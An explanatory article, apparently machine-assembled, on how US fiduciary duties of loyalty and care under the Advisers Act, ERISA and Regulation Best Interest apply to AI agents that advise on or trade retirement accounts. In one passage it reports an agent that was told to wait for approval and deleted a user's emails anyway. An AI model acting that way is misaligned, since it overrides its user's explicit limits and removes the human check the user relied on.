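# Fiduciary duties of loyalty and care for AI agents that manage personal retirement savings

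## Retirement accounts, the two duties and what AI agents now do

A fiduciary is a person or firm legally required to act for someone else's benefit within a defined role. United States law gives that status to many of the people who manage retirement savings or advise on them, mainly through two federal statutes. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 (the Advisers Act) governs people paid for investment advice, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces it. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs private workplace retirement plans, which the Department of Labor (DOL) oversees.

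Congress wrote both statutes for human advisers and managers, but software now does part of their work. Robo-advisers came first. They are registered advisers whose programs assign and rebalance portfolios from a questionnaire, usually by fixed rules. AI agents are newer programs built on language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. They pursue a goal through several steps and can act in accounts as well as answer questions. Whether the existing duties can govern such software matters in practice because errors in retirement accounts are unusually hard to repair.

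### Why mistakes in retirement accounts last

A 401(k) plan is a retirement account offered through an employer. The employer chooses the plan and its menu of funds. Workers contribute part of their salary and, in many plans, choose among those funds. A person opens an individual retirement account (IRA) without an employer, at a bank, broker or fund company, and usually has a far wider choice of investments. In the traditional form of both accounts, the saver generally owes no income tax on the money until withdrawing it. In return, Congress limits annual contributions and penalises most early withdrawals.

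A rollover moves retirement savings from one account to another, usually from a former employer's 401(k) plan to an IRA. The safe method is a direct rollover, in which the plan pays the new account and withholds no tax. If the plan pays the worker instead, it must withhold 20% for income tax, and the worker has 60 days to deposit the money in another retirement account. In an IRS example, Jordan, aged 42, takes $10,000 out of a 401(k) plan and receives $8,000. To avoid tax on the withdrawal, she has to deposit the full $10,000, using $2,000 from elsewhere. If she rolls over only the $8,000, the other $2,000 counts as income and is normally subject to an extra 10% tax, here $200. With a $200,000 account, a worker who ticks one wrong box on a form could have to find $40,000 within 60 days.

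The IRS's *Topic no. 413, Rollovers from retirement plans* sets out waivers for certain missed deadlines, and the extra 10% tax applies to people under 59½. A saver may make only one 60-day rollover from IRA to IRA in any 12 months, counting all of his or her IRAs together, and this limit is easy to break without noticing. If the saver makes a second rollover, the money becomes taxable income, the 10% tax may apply, and the IRS may charge a further 6% for every year the deposit stays in the receiving account. Direct transfers between IRA providers do not count towards the limit.

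A saver cannot always reverse a rollover, because a 401(k) plan has no obligation to accept incoming money. Once the money has moved, the receiving account's rules determine the investment options, the fees and the rights to payment, according to the notice that CCCERA, a California public pension fund, gives its members.

Trades inside the account trigger no tax, but the saver cannot simply replace money lost on a bad one, because annual contributions are limited. The 2026 limits are $24,500 for a 401(k) plan and $7,500 for an IRA, according to the IRS's *401(k) limit increases to $24,500 for 2026, IRA limit increases to $7,500* (2025). For 2027, the 401(k) limit rises to $25,500 and the IRA limit stays the same, according to *IRS raises 401(k) contribution limit by $1,000 for 2027* (Stimson, 2026). Workers aged 50 and over may contribute somewhat more. At the ordinary IRA limit, depositing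 $100,000 takes more than 13 years, and the saver might have made those contributions anyway.

Small, steady errors can do as much harm as dramatic ones, even when nothing looks like a mistake on any particular day. The Department of Labor's *A Look At 401(k) Plan Fees* gives the example of a worker with $25,000 in a 401(k) plan, 35 years to go and no further contributions, whose investments return 7% a year before costs. The account grows to $227,000 if fees are 0.5%, but only to $163,000, or 28% less, if they are 1.5%.

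### Care and loyalty

The fee example also helps explain why the law imposes fiduciary duties. A client who hires an adviser hands over power, sometimes including the power to trade without asking. The client also usually knows less than the adviser. GAO, the audit office of Congress, surveyed 401(k) participants and found that 41% wrongly believed they paid no fees, and that 45% could not work out the cost of their investments from the disclosures they were shown. Even a client who reads every statement cannot watch the adviser's decisions, because statements show the trades that were made but not the cheaper fund the adviser passed over. A contract can deal with risks that both sides can describe in advance, and fiduciary duty covers the rest by requiring the adviser to act in the client's interests.

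Courts and the SEC have derived investment advisers' fiduciary duty from the Advisers Act's ban on fraud. The Act itself does not define the duty. The fullest official account is the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), which divides it into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires an adviser to act with the skill, inquiry and diligence that the role demands. This includes giving advice in the client's best interest, seeking the best execution of trades where the adviser picks the broker, and monitoring over the course of the relationship. The duty of loyalty forbids an adviser to place its own interests ahead of the client's. An adviser must eliminate its conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

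In its draft wording of the loyalty duty, the SEC told advisers to put the client's interest "first". An industry group objected that this asked for more than the older wording, under which an adviser must not "subordinate" the client's interest, and the SEC went back to the older wording. It maintained that a conflict is not in itself a violation if the client consents after disclosure, but that the adviser must still act in the client's best interest. It also maintained that client and adviser may agree on a narrow service but cannot waive the whole duty by contract. The SEC states in a footnote that all of this applies to robo-advisers.

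Section 404 of ERISA, published in govinfo's official text as *Title 29—Labor § 1104*, sets out fiduciaries' duties. The duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary to act "solely in the interest of the participants and beneficiaries" and for the "exclusive purpose" of providing benefits and defraying reasonable expenses. The duty of care, which ERISA lawyers call prudence, requires the care, skill, prudence and diligence of "a prudent man acting in a like capacity and familiar with such matters". Fiduciaries must also diversify the plan's investments and follow the plan's documents where they are consistent with the statute.

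Because the standard refers to someone "familiar with such matters", Doyle and Carson call it the "prudent expert" rule in *You're a fiduciary — now what?*, a guide from the asset manager Capital Group. They warn employers that doing their best may not be enough if they lack the necessary knowledge. They also describe ERISA as a law of process, under which a fiduciary need not predict the market but must be able to show how and why it reached a decision.

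ERISA is stricter than the Advisers Act on loyalty. An adviser under the Advisers Act may keep a conflict of interest after full disclosure and informed consent, while ERISA bans many conflicted dealings unless an exemption applies. The two statutes' duties of care are more similar, though ERISA expressly requires a fiduciary to meet the standard of someone who knows the field.

Section 404 protects money in a workplace plan but generally not in an IRA that a person opens alone, although the tax code has its own list of banned dealings for IRAs. A rollover from a 401(k) plan to an IRA therefore moves savings out of the stricter rules, often permanently. The SEC treats a recommendation to roll over as itself investment advice, subject to the full duty.

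### One instruction, two kinds of software

Suppose a 40-year-old worker wants to invest savings for retirement at 67. A typical robo-adviser doesn't have to interpret that goal in the worker's own words, because it uses a fixed questionnaire about age, income, retirement date and how the client would react if the market fell by a fifth. Code turns the answers into a score, which determines which of a limited set of portfolios the client gets. The firm's staff designed these portfolios beforehand, and the one for someone 27 years from retirement might hold perhaps 80% stocks and 20% bonds. The program buys the funds and trades back to the target mix when the holdings drift past a set threshold. The same answers always produce the same portfolio, so a compliance officer can read the rule and test it on thousands of invented clients before any real client signs up.

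A language-model agent starts with a goal that the worker states in a sentence, and the model selects the steps. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) explains that such an agent runs on the same kind of model as a chatbot but can also call outside tools, query databases and retain information from one task to the next. It may ask the worker six questions or none. It may look up the balance of an old 401(k) plan and propose a rollover that nobody had mentioned. If the worker repeats the request the next day, it may choose different funds.

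| Step | Rule-based robo-adviser | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the client | Fixed questionnaire | Model chooses what to ask and which records to read |
| Setting the mix of stocks and bonds | Fixed scoring rule | Model's choice, unless the deployer requires a fixed calculation |
| Picking funds | List approved by the firm's staff | Model's choice among whatever its tools can reach |
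| Placing the order | Fixed code | Model writes the order; fixed code at the broker checks and executes it |
| Later changes | Fixed drift threshold or calendar | Model's choice of when to look and what to change, within any schedule the deployer sets |
| Access to money | Fixed code | Fixed code: login, permissions, any cap on funds |

A lot of ordinary code therefore remains around the model, and a careful designer can add more. For instance, the designer could require the agent to get its stock and bond mix from the same scoring rule that a robo-adviser uses. The model would still supply the inputs, though, and if it supplied the wrong retirement age, the rule would produce the wrong portfolio even if it calculated correctly.

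Human approval is one of these design choices. Some agents wait for it before each action, and others run a whole sequence unsupervised. A pause enforced by code is much more reliable than one that is only in the instructions, because an instruction is text that the model processes and may fail to follow. Genasci Smith and colleagues recount a case from February 2026 in which a security researcher at Meta told her agent, OpenClaw, to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. It deleted emails anyway, which a lock in the code would have prevented.

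Under fiduciary law, which is concerned with how decisions are made, the main difference between robo-advisers and AI agents is that a robo-adviser's reasoning is written down before it has any clients. With an agent, the firm has a log of what the software did and perhaps an explanation written by the model, which may not match what actually produced the choice. In both cases the duties stay with people and firms, because software has no legal personhood and, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, no assets to pay a judgment.

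### Four arrangements

Those people and firms vary with how the software reaches the saver. Usually one company, the developer, trains the underlying model and another, the deployer, offers the agent to users, but the same company can do both.

A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT in its ordinary form, answers questions and leaves the saver to act on the answers, but it can still do harm. Cohen (2026), in *AI told this client when to retire. Mission Wealth's advisors disagreed*, reports an account from Dannell Stuart, the president of an advisory firm. Clients had asked an AI tool whether they could afford to retire, and it gave them a reassuring probability of success. The firm's planning software, given the same case, showed the money running out. Stuart has an interest in telling such stories and gave no figures. It is still believable that the tool misled the clients, because they entered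 what they thought were the basic assumptions, and finding the right ones is a large part of an adviser's work.

A firm-run agent is one that a registered adviser or broker operates for its clients. It is the kind of agent most like a robo-adviser, and the regulated firm is easy to identify. An AI tool that only staff use does not count. For example, Stuart's firm gives its advisers a business version of ChatGPT for analysing portfolios, but clients still deal with a human adviser rather than the software.

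Workers use a plan-provided agent through their workplace retirement plan, so the employer and ERISA are involved. Vanguard, which runs 401(k) plans for employers, offers participants retirement planning through an AI chat on its website. In a Vanguard demonstration, the assistant does not trade, but it uses data from a participant's own account to estimate that the savings may last 35 years.

The last type is the customer-connected agent, an outside company's agent that a customer links to their own account. Robinhood (2026), a brokerage, began to allow this in May for separate accounts that the customer funds. The company that holds the money and the company whose software chooses the trades may have no relationship beyond a technical connection. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that agents commonly log in with credentials the user has shared, so the agent looks like the user to the institution.

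### How many people ask AI about money

The best current figures come from a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 American adults by Gallup and the brokerage firm Edward Jones, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans trust financial advisors most so why is there an engagement gap?* (2026). Three-quarters of them had sought financial guidance in the past year, and 18% of that group had used AI tools, as Kemp reported for Gallup in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*. That is between 13% and 14% of all adults. Some coverage, including Cohen's, wrongly gave the 18% as a share of all adults, while the Associated Press report by Morga (2026) correctly gave it as a share of those who had sought guidance.

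AI use is higher among younger people, at about one in four Gen Z and millennials compared with 7% of baby boomers, the generation in or near retirement. It is also higher among people Gallup classes as financially stressed. Of those who sought guidance, 21% had turned to AI and only 14% to a professional adviser, compared with 15% and 60% of the financially fulfilled. So the savers most likely to rely on AI are often those with no human adviser to catch its errors.

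According to Kemp, no more than three in ten American adults have at least some confidence in AI's financial expertise, and 3% have a great deal, while 79% have at least some confidence in financial advisers. Gallup asked about guidance, not control of an account, so its 18% figure doesn't measure how many people let an agent trade.

A TD Bank survey found much higher use than Gallup did, with 77% of Gen Z saying they use AI to make financial decisions, according to American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*. TD's question was looser than Gallup's and probably covers a good deal of budgeting and bargain-hunting. Only 18% of TD's respondents would trust AI to make financial recommendations on its own, and 48% said human review of its guidance would raise their confidence.

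## When advice or control makes someone a fiduciary

Many people who ask AI for financial guidance may get answers for which no fiduciary is responsible. Whether a company owes duties of care and loyalty depends on its role, and the Advisers Act and ERISA define that role differently. A company may therefore owe duties under both statutes, one or neither for what looks to the saver like the same service.

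### Advice, business and compensation

Section 202(a)(11) of the Advisers Act defines an investment adviser as anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. An adviser must generally register with the SEC or a state. The fiduciary duty derives from the Act's ban on fraud, which also covers unregistered advisers, so a company cannot avoid the duty by failing to register.

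AI agents easily meet the first element, advice about securities. Telling a saver to sell a stock fund and buy a bond fund is advice about securities, but telling them to pay off a credit card is not. Managing an account also counts, so a firm is still advising the client if its agent trades without explanation. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a law firm's guide for brokers and advisers, treats recommendations from a chain of automated steps like any other investment advice when a registered adviser uses them.

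The other two elements, being in the business of giving advice and receiving compensation for it, are harder to apply to a general chatbot. Under SEC staff guidance from 1987, a firm is in the advice business if it holds itself out as an adviser or gives specific advice on more than rare occasions. Chatbot developers do not usually hold themselves out as advisers, but their models may discuss particular funds with many people every day. Compensation means any economic benefit and need not be a separate fee for advice. A monthly subscription could therefore qualify, but it is less clear whether a free service would.

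Even when an agent clearly gives advice, it may be unclear whose advice it is. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), written by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, lists three candidates: the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it and the firm that licenses it to users. The lawyers expect the SEC to decide case by case through enforcement, possibly followed by years of litigation.

### Can a chatbot be a publisher?

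A company whose product discusses investments with millions of people might prefer to be treated as a publisher, because the Advisers Act's definition of an investment adviser excludes the publisher of a genuine "business or financial publication of general and regular circulation". The leading case is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe's firm lost its SEC registration after he was convicted of several offences, including taking a client's money. He kept selling investment newsletters, and the SEC sued to stop him. The US Supreme Court ruled in his favour, finding that Congress had mainly wanted to regulate personalised advice and that the newsletters fell within the exclusion.

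Wilson Sonsini's *Information or Advice* sets out the Court's three conditions. The publication must give only impersonal advice, its commentary must be genuine and disinterested, and it must circulate generally and regularly, not from time to time in response to market events.

A chatbot's generic answers could meet the first condition. If a thousand people ask what an index fund is and get much the same explanation, the chatbot works rather like a reference book. But when a user gives their age, salary and 401(k) balance and asks what to buy, the chatbot fits its answer to those facts. That is personalised advice in the ordinary sense, even though no human wrote it.

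A publication can offer some customisation and still qualify for the exclusion. In *Lingley v. Seeking Alpha* (2024), a federal court in New York dismissed a claim that a subscription site for stock research was an unregistered adviser. According to Katten's *Judge Dismisses Case Against Seeking Alpha*, the court looked past surface-level customisation and considered whether the publication truly gave personalised advice. Katten still advises auto-trading platform operators and model portfolio providers to be careful. In 2000, by contrast, a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss the SEC's fraud case against Yun Soo Oh Park, a stock-picker who ran a paid website and also corresponded with subscribers individually. A chatbot that discusses a saver's own account looks much more like Park's correspondence than Seeking Alpha's website.

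Developers may have a fallback argument under the First Amendment. The majority in *Lowe* relied on the wording of the statute, so it did not decide whether the amendment would let the government license this kind of speech. The argument would be weaker for an agent that places orders, because placing a trade is more than speech.

### Registering an adviser that exists only online

The operator of a firm-run agent generally accepts that it is an adviser and has to work out where to register. Small advisers normally register with states. In 2002 the SEC let advisers that work through an interactive website register with it instead, since they might otherwise need to register in many states at once. SEC staff found that nearly half of the advisers relying on this exception were ineligible, according to White & Case's *SEC Modernizes Internet Adviser Rule*.

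The SEC (2024) tightened the internet adviser exemption in March 2024. An internet adviser must now have a working interactive website at all times and use it to advise more than one client on an ongoing basis. The SEC also removed an allowance for advising fewer than 15 clients by other means in any 12 months. Goodwin's *The SEC Amends the Internet Adviser Exemption* (2024) notes that the new term "operational interactive website" is meant to include digital platforms and future technology, so it should cover an agent in a phone app. Firms had to comply by 31 March 2025. PolicyRisk's *SEC Targets Outdated Internet Advisers for Registration Purge* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the SEC gave notice that it would cancel registrations still based on the old exemption.

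A start-up whose advice comes entirely from an agent can therefore register with the SEC. But if the firm's staff telephone clients to expand on or correct the agent's recommendations, the firm is no longer advising exclusively through the internet and risks losing the exemption. A small firm that wants human advisers to back up its agent may have to register with the states instead.

### What brokers owe

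Brokers are excluded from the definition of investment adviser if their advice is solely incidental to brokerage and they receive no special compensation for it. The SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest in 2019 to raise the standard for these firms. When a broker recommends a security or investment strategy to a retail customer, it must act in the customer's best interest at that time and may not put its own interest first. It must also disclose material facts about the relationship, address its conflicts of interest and maintain compliance procedures. Debevoise explains that a broker must have considered the costs, the customer's investment profile and the reasonably available alternatives to show that a recommendation was in the customer's best interest. Unlike an investment adviser, a broker generally has no duty to monitor the account afterwards.

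A broker's duty to act in the customer's best interest starts with a recommendation, and a broker that simply executes a customer's order has not made one. With customer-connected agents, the investment decisions behind an agent's orders are the user's own under Robinhood's terms, as LexBlog describes them, even if the user has let the agent trade without approval. If that is right, Robinhood has made no recommendation and the duty does not apply.

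In a June letter to the SEC, Foster and Sherman (2026) and other House Democrats pointed out that brokers' disclaimers deny that the broker supervises, monitors or audits the agents. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's obligations and when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser, and they requested answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a blog post, found no public reply by 13 August, though its author adds that agencies often answer such letters late or privately.

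SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. As elmerdata.ai observes, his position settles who is responsible when a broker builds its own agent. It does not identify the deployer when a broker provides the account, another company provides the agent, and the customer connects the two.

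The agent's developer or operator might be a broker, which the Securities Exchange Act defines as someone in the business of effecting securities transactions for others. Debevoise considers this possible where a company designs or sells a tool to help place other people's trades. In April 2026, SEC staff reassured some software providers about broker registration, but only for crypto interfaces. The staff statement excludes providers that make recommendations or route orders, according to Mondaq's *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration*, so it would not help the operator of a trading agent.

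More guidance may be slow to come. In February, the SEC official Daly said a model might raise questions such as whether it would require registration as an adviser, according to Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue*. By October, the agency's investment management director was telling advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

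### Control over a workplace plan's money

ERISA has a separate definition of a fiduciary, in section 3(21). The two ways to meet it that matter for agents are control and paid investment advice. A person is a fiduciary to the extent that he or she exercises discretion over the management of a plan, or "any authority or control" over the management or disposition of its assets. The person's actions count for more than a job title or contract wording.

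A DOL regulation protects brokers from being treated as fiduciaries when they only carry out orders that specify the security, the quantity, the price range and the period in which to trade. The regulation does not mention AI agents, but the distinction between carrying out orders and choosing investments is useful for analyzing them. A worker who tells an agent to buy $500 of a named fund today leaves it almost nothing to decide. If the worker instead tells it to invest the whole account for retirement at 67 and turns off approvals, the agent chooses the investments, and the company operating it is probably a fiduciary.

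A company can be a fiduciary even if the employer did not hire it. Suppose a worker gives an outside AI agent the password to a 401(k) account, and the agent moves money from one fund to another. The company operating the agent arguably controls plan assets, although it has no agreement with the plan and the employer may not know it exists. The company could reply that the worker is in control because the worker set the goal and can withdraw access at any time. I expect that argument to be weaker the less the worker sees of each trade, but the question is unsettled.

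DOL recently drew a similar line for proxy advisers, the firms that advise investors on how to vote their shares. Its April 2026 guidance, discussed in Mayer Brown's *DOL Issues New Guidance Targeting Retirement Plan Proxy Voting* (2026), distinguishes firms that are fiduciaries because of their advice from those that are fiduciaries because of their function. A firm paid to recommend votes may fall under the advice test, while one with authority to cast the votes falls under the control test. Permission to trade moves an AI agent from the advice test to the control test in much the same way.

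Employers can also hand investment decisions to a professional by appointing an investment manager under section 3(38). The manager must be a registered investment adviser, a bank or an insurance company, have the power to manage, buy and sell plan assets, and acknowledge in writing that it is a fiduciary. Software cannot hold the position because it cannot register or take on an obligation, and an acknowledgment generated by a model binds nobody unless a company adopts it. A registered adviser, which could include one registered under the internet rule, can be the manager and use an agent to do the work.

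### The five-part test for advice

Where an agent recommends and the worker decides, the control test usually drops out and the advice test applies. ERISA covers anyone who gives investment advice for a fee, "direct or indirect". In 1975 DOL narrowed this with a test whose five parts must all be met, as Mercer's *DOL revives narrower definition of fiduciary investment advice* (2026) sets out:

1. The person advises on the value of securities or other property, or recommends investing in, buying or selling them.
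2. The person does this on a regular basis.
3. There is a mutual agreement, arrangement or understanding, written or otherwise, about the advice.
4. Under that understanding, the advice will serve as a primary basis for investment decisions.
5. The advice will be individualised to the needs of the plan.

An agent that looks up a worker's age and balance and proposes a particular fund easily meets the first and last parts. Whether its advice is regular depends on how the worker uses it. One conversation about one fund is not regular advice, but a monthly review with proposed changes very likely is. The answer is less clear for a general chatbot that a worker consults twenty times a year, always on the worker's own initiative, and that retains nothing between conversations. The worker has a regular source of advice, but the developer may have no continuing relationship with the worker's account.

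The requirement of a mutual understanding is probably the biggest obstacle to treating general chatbots as fiduciaries. A developer can state in its terms that users should not rely on the output as financial advice, and a user's belief to the contrary does not make the understanding mutual. However, the words "or otherwise" allow for evidence from conduct. A company that advertises an agent as a way to stop worrying about a 401(k) plan would have trouble arguing that users were not meant to rely on it.

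The advice only has to be *a* primary basis for decisions, so advice to a worker who also reads the fund's fact sheet can still meet the fourth part. Advice to someone who approves whatever the agent proposes clearly meets it. There is seldom doubt about payment for a plan-provided agent, since the vendor usually charges the plan in some way. A general chatbot's subscription is compensation too, but its developer could argue that the user is paying for a general tool and not for investment advice.

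### The 2024 rule and the one-time rollover

The requirement of regular advice matters most at a rollover, which can involve a worker's entire savings and may happen only once. DOL has tried repeatedly to bring this advice under ERISA. Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks* (2026) traces the effort to a 2010 proposal, which DOL withdrew a year later. In 2018 a federal appeals court overturned the next version, from 2016. In 2020 DOL kept the five-part test but reinterpreted it so that a first recommendation to roll over could be the start of regular advice, if the adviser expected to keep advising the saver about the IRA. Courts in two cases found this reading inconsistent with the test, according to Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test* (2026).

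The Retirement Security Rule of 2024 would have replaced the test. According to Principal's *Retirement Plans Compliance News* (2026), an advice fiduciary would generally have been anyone paid to make an investment recommendation to a retirement investor. One recommendation could have been enough, so the operator of an AI agent that proposed a single rollover could have become a fiduciary. The rule also put less weight on mutual agreement and more on whether a reasonable investor would see the recommendation as expert, individualised and fit to rely on, so a disclaimer in the terms of use would have given the operator less protection.

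The rule never took effect. Industry groups sued in two federal courts in Texas, which suspended it in July 2024. DOL later withdrew its appeal (Salkin 2026, *ERISA's Five-Part Test Defining Investment-Advice Fiduciary Formally Reinstated*), and the two courts vacated the rule on 12 and 17 March 2026. On 18 March, DOL announced that it was removing the rule and restoring the five-part test (US Department of Labor 2026), and its notice appeared in the Federal Register two days later. Assistant Secretary Daniel Aronowitz said the rule had wrongly made fiduciaries of brokers and insurance agents who had no relationship of trust and confidence with the saver. DOL has no current plans for another rule on the subject.

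In April, DOL settled a lawsuit over the 2020 interpretation by reinstating a 2005 advisory opinion known as the Deseret letter. Mercer explains that under this opinion, a recommendation to take money out of a plan is generally not fiduciary advice, even when it comes with advice on how to invest the proceeds, unless the person making it is already a fiduciary of the plan. RIA Compliance Consultants' *Rollover Compliance After the Vacatur of the DOL’s 2024 Fiduciary Rule* (2026) likewise warns that rollover advice within an existing advisory relationship may still bring fiduciary obligations.

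If a plan-provided agent already gives a worker regular advice on the plan's funds, its operator probably remains a fiduciary when the agent advises on rollovers. Oddly, the operator of an outside agent that has never dealt with the worker will generally owe no ERISA duty, even if the agent recommends moving the whole balance. The Advisers Act still covers that recommendation if the operator is an investment adviser, but a company that is neither an adviser nor a broker may have no federal fiduciary or best-interest duty.

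Industry groups told Bloomberg Government that they welcomed the certainty. Tim Hauser, a former senior DOL official, thought it would not last, because the world of 1975 was so different. He has a point, since Congress did not create the 401(k) plan until 1978, and the test was not designed for millions of workers choosing their own investments. Even so, DOL's latest proposal, issued in November, leaves the definition alone. Almazora (2026), in *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*, reports that it would amend fiduciaries' investment duties to make environmental, social and governance funds a rare choice.

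### Where education becomes advice

Employers and their vendors can teach workers about investing without becoming fiduciaries. DOL's Interpretive Bulletin 96-1 (1996) describes four kinds of safe material: information about the plan, general financial information, model portfolios for hypothetical savers, and interactive tools that let workers estimate their needs and compare investment mixes. The models must be based on generally accepted investment theories, and their assumptions must be disclosed. For interactive tools, the resulting mix must also correlate objectively with the information the worker enters.

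A fixed calculator can meet that condition because anyone can inspect the formula. It is less clear that a language model can, because it may produce a different investment mix from the same facts the next day. An assistant that uses a conventional calculator and explains the result is more likely to meet it. Vanguard's savings estimates look like education if the assistant does not tell the participant what to buy. According to Mercer, DOL has not specified whether it still treats information about annuities and regular withdrawals as education, which leaves some doubt about tools for people nearing retirement.

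A conversation can also turn into advice gradually. Li, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Between the Lines*, studied this problem at the asset manager BlackRock. In their example, a user starts by asking what ETFs (exchange-traded funds) are, and the follow-up questions lead towards personal guidance. The researchers used a language model to write conversations with different kinds of users, assistants and investments. In one set, the advice built up step by step to an explicit recommendation. In the other, it emerged from the context, and no single message would have raised concern by itself. They then tested whether language models could detect the advice.

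The contextual cases were much harder to classify, even when the models had tailored examples. A filter that checks each message separately is therefore a poor way to stop a chatbot from going beyond education into advice. The conversations were synthetic, so the experiment does not measure how often real chatbots do this. Another language model produced the reference labels, so a court might disagree with some of them.

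### The same definition, fewer duties in an IRA

Section 4975 of the tax code uses much the same definition of a fiduciary for IRAs as ERISA does, and the restored five-part test applies there too, as Sidley's *Out With the New, In With the Old* (2026) explains. Unlike ERISA, the tax code has no duty of prudence. It bans self-dealing and other prohibited transactions and enforces the ban with an excise tax that starts at 15% of the amount involved for each year. An exemption lets firms receive some otherwise banned payments for advice, but it excludes advice generated solely by software, as ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports.

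Suppose an agent puts a 64-year-old's entire IRA into one technology stock, and the agent's operator gains nothing from the choice. The operator may be a fiduciary under the tax code and still not have broken any of the code's rules. The saver would have to rely on the Advisers Act, Regulation Best Interest or state law.

The table's ERISA answers on control and advice also show who is a fiduciary under the tax code when the account is an IRA.

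| Test | General chatbot | Firm-run agent | Plan-provided agent | Customer-connected agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers Act | **Unsettled** for personalised answers; generic information is probably outside | Yes, if an adviser runs it; a broker may have its own exclusion | Yes, if the vendor is paid for personalised securities advice; no for education alone | **Unsettled** whether the adviser is the developer, the deployer or the platform |
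| Regulation Best Interest | No, unless a broker offers it and it makes recommendations | Yes, if a broker runs it and it makes recommendations | Only if a broker makes recommendations through it | **Unsettled** whether the broker owes more than it does on a customer's own order |
| ERISA: control | No, because it cannot trade | Yes, if it chooses trades in a plan account | Yes, if it chooses trades; no if it only informs | **Unsettled**; the operator may have control if the agent chooses trades in a plan account |
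| ERISA: five-part advice test | Usually no; **unsettled** for regular, personalised use | Yes, if it gives regular, individual advice on plan assets | Yes, if it gives regular, individual advice; no for education | **Unsettled**; depends on regular use and a mutual understanding |
| ERISA section 3(38) manager | No | The firm can be, if it qualifies and the plan appoints it | The vendor can be, on the same conditions | No, unless the plan appoints a qualified operator |

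## The duty of care: matching a portfolio to the client

Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation, a company that advises an ordinary saver as a fiduciary must make a reasonable inquiry into the saver's finances, financial sophistication, investment experience and goals before it picks any funds. It must also reasonably believe, based on what it learns, that its advice is in the saver's best interest. How much it must ask depends on the job. An adviser drawing up a full financial plan would normally ask about income, debts, taxes, marital status and insurance, while an adviser hired by an institution to run a bond portfolio needs to understand only the institution's goals for that portfolio.

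Brokers have a similar duty under Regulation Best Interest whenever they make a recommendation. The rule lists what belongs in a customer's investment profile, including age, tax status, other investments, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. ERISA has no such list, but it focuses on process rather than results, so how thoroughly a fiduciary investigates is central there too.

Suitability therefore depends on how well the portfolio matches the client at the time of the advice, whatever the portfolio later returns. A suitable portfolio can still lose a third of its value in a crash. An adviser with a continuing relationship must also keep reviewing the match, and those reviews depend on a proper initial assessment.

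### What the adviser has to ask

In February 2017, SEC staff published guidance on how robo-advisers could meet the inquiry requirement with an online questionnaire. Some of the questionnaires they had seen asked for little more than age, income and goals. Some also left clients no room to explain an answer, and nobody at the firm would follow up.

The staff suggested that firms consider whether their questions gather enough information to support a suitable recommendation, and whether clients can understand them, perhaps with the help of pop-up explanations. If a client's answers conflict, the software could alert the client or flag the file for a person to review. If clients may choose a portfolio other than the recommended one, the firm could explain its recommendation. The guidance is staff opinion and not a binding rule, but it is a useful list of the ways an inquiry can fail.

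Unlike a form, a language-model agent can ask follow-up questions, but it may also ask no questions. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) cites an experiment in which conversational AI advisers matched humans at drawing out clients' preferences, but gave poor advice when they got those preferences wrong.

Savers leave out a lot when no one asks them for details. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send to an AI adviser. The descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words. About two-thirds included a specific number, but only a third included a dollar amount. When they asked how to invest, 40% mentioned their attitude to risk. The researchers sent the messages to GPT-5.2, which had to answer in 200 words or fewer without asking follow-up questions.

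If savers had followed the model's answers, most would have moved closer to standard economic advice, with more money in diversified stock funds, less stock after about age 45 and larger emergency savings. But the researchers could explain how much the model told people to save only by assuming that savers valued future spending slightly more than present spending, which is an odd preference to attribute to people who had not expressed it.

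Choukhmane and colleagues then added each person's age, income, savings and other details to the messages, but the advice barely changed. It improved in some respects when they replaced the savers' messages with a structured prompt, which also supplied assumptions about returns and taxes and told the model to act as a professional trained in life-cycle planning. This is a problem for a firm that plans to meet its duty by collecting more data, because the inquiry requirement assumes that the adviser will use the data.

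If the agent never asks about risk, it has to guess the client's attitude to it. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, had three models from 2024 complete the brokerage Charles Schwab's investor questionnaire 100 times each, telling them only to imagine being an individual investor. GPT-4o's answers were moderately aggressive, while those of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 were moderate. GPT-4o's average risk score was 13 when the prompt gave the investor below-average wealth and 30 when it gave the investor above-average wealth. These models are old, and they were answering as investors, not advising them. Still, the experiment shows how a model's guess can replace the client's own answer.

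### Willingness and capacity

In everyday speech, "risk tolerance" covers both willingness and capacity. Willingness is how much risk a client is prepared to take, and only the client can report it. Capacity is how much loss the client could absorb without giving up the goal. Capacity depends on facts such as age, income, debts, other savings and when the client will need the money.

A 63-year-old has $150,000 in an IRA and no other savings, plans to retire in two years, and describes herself as an aggressive investor. With 90% of the account in stocks, a 40% fall in the market would cost her $54,000 just before she started withdrawals. She is willing to take the risk but has little capacity for it. A 30-year-old with a secure job who refuses all risk has the opposite problem, since he could wait out several crashes but may sell in the first one.

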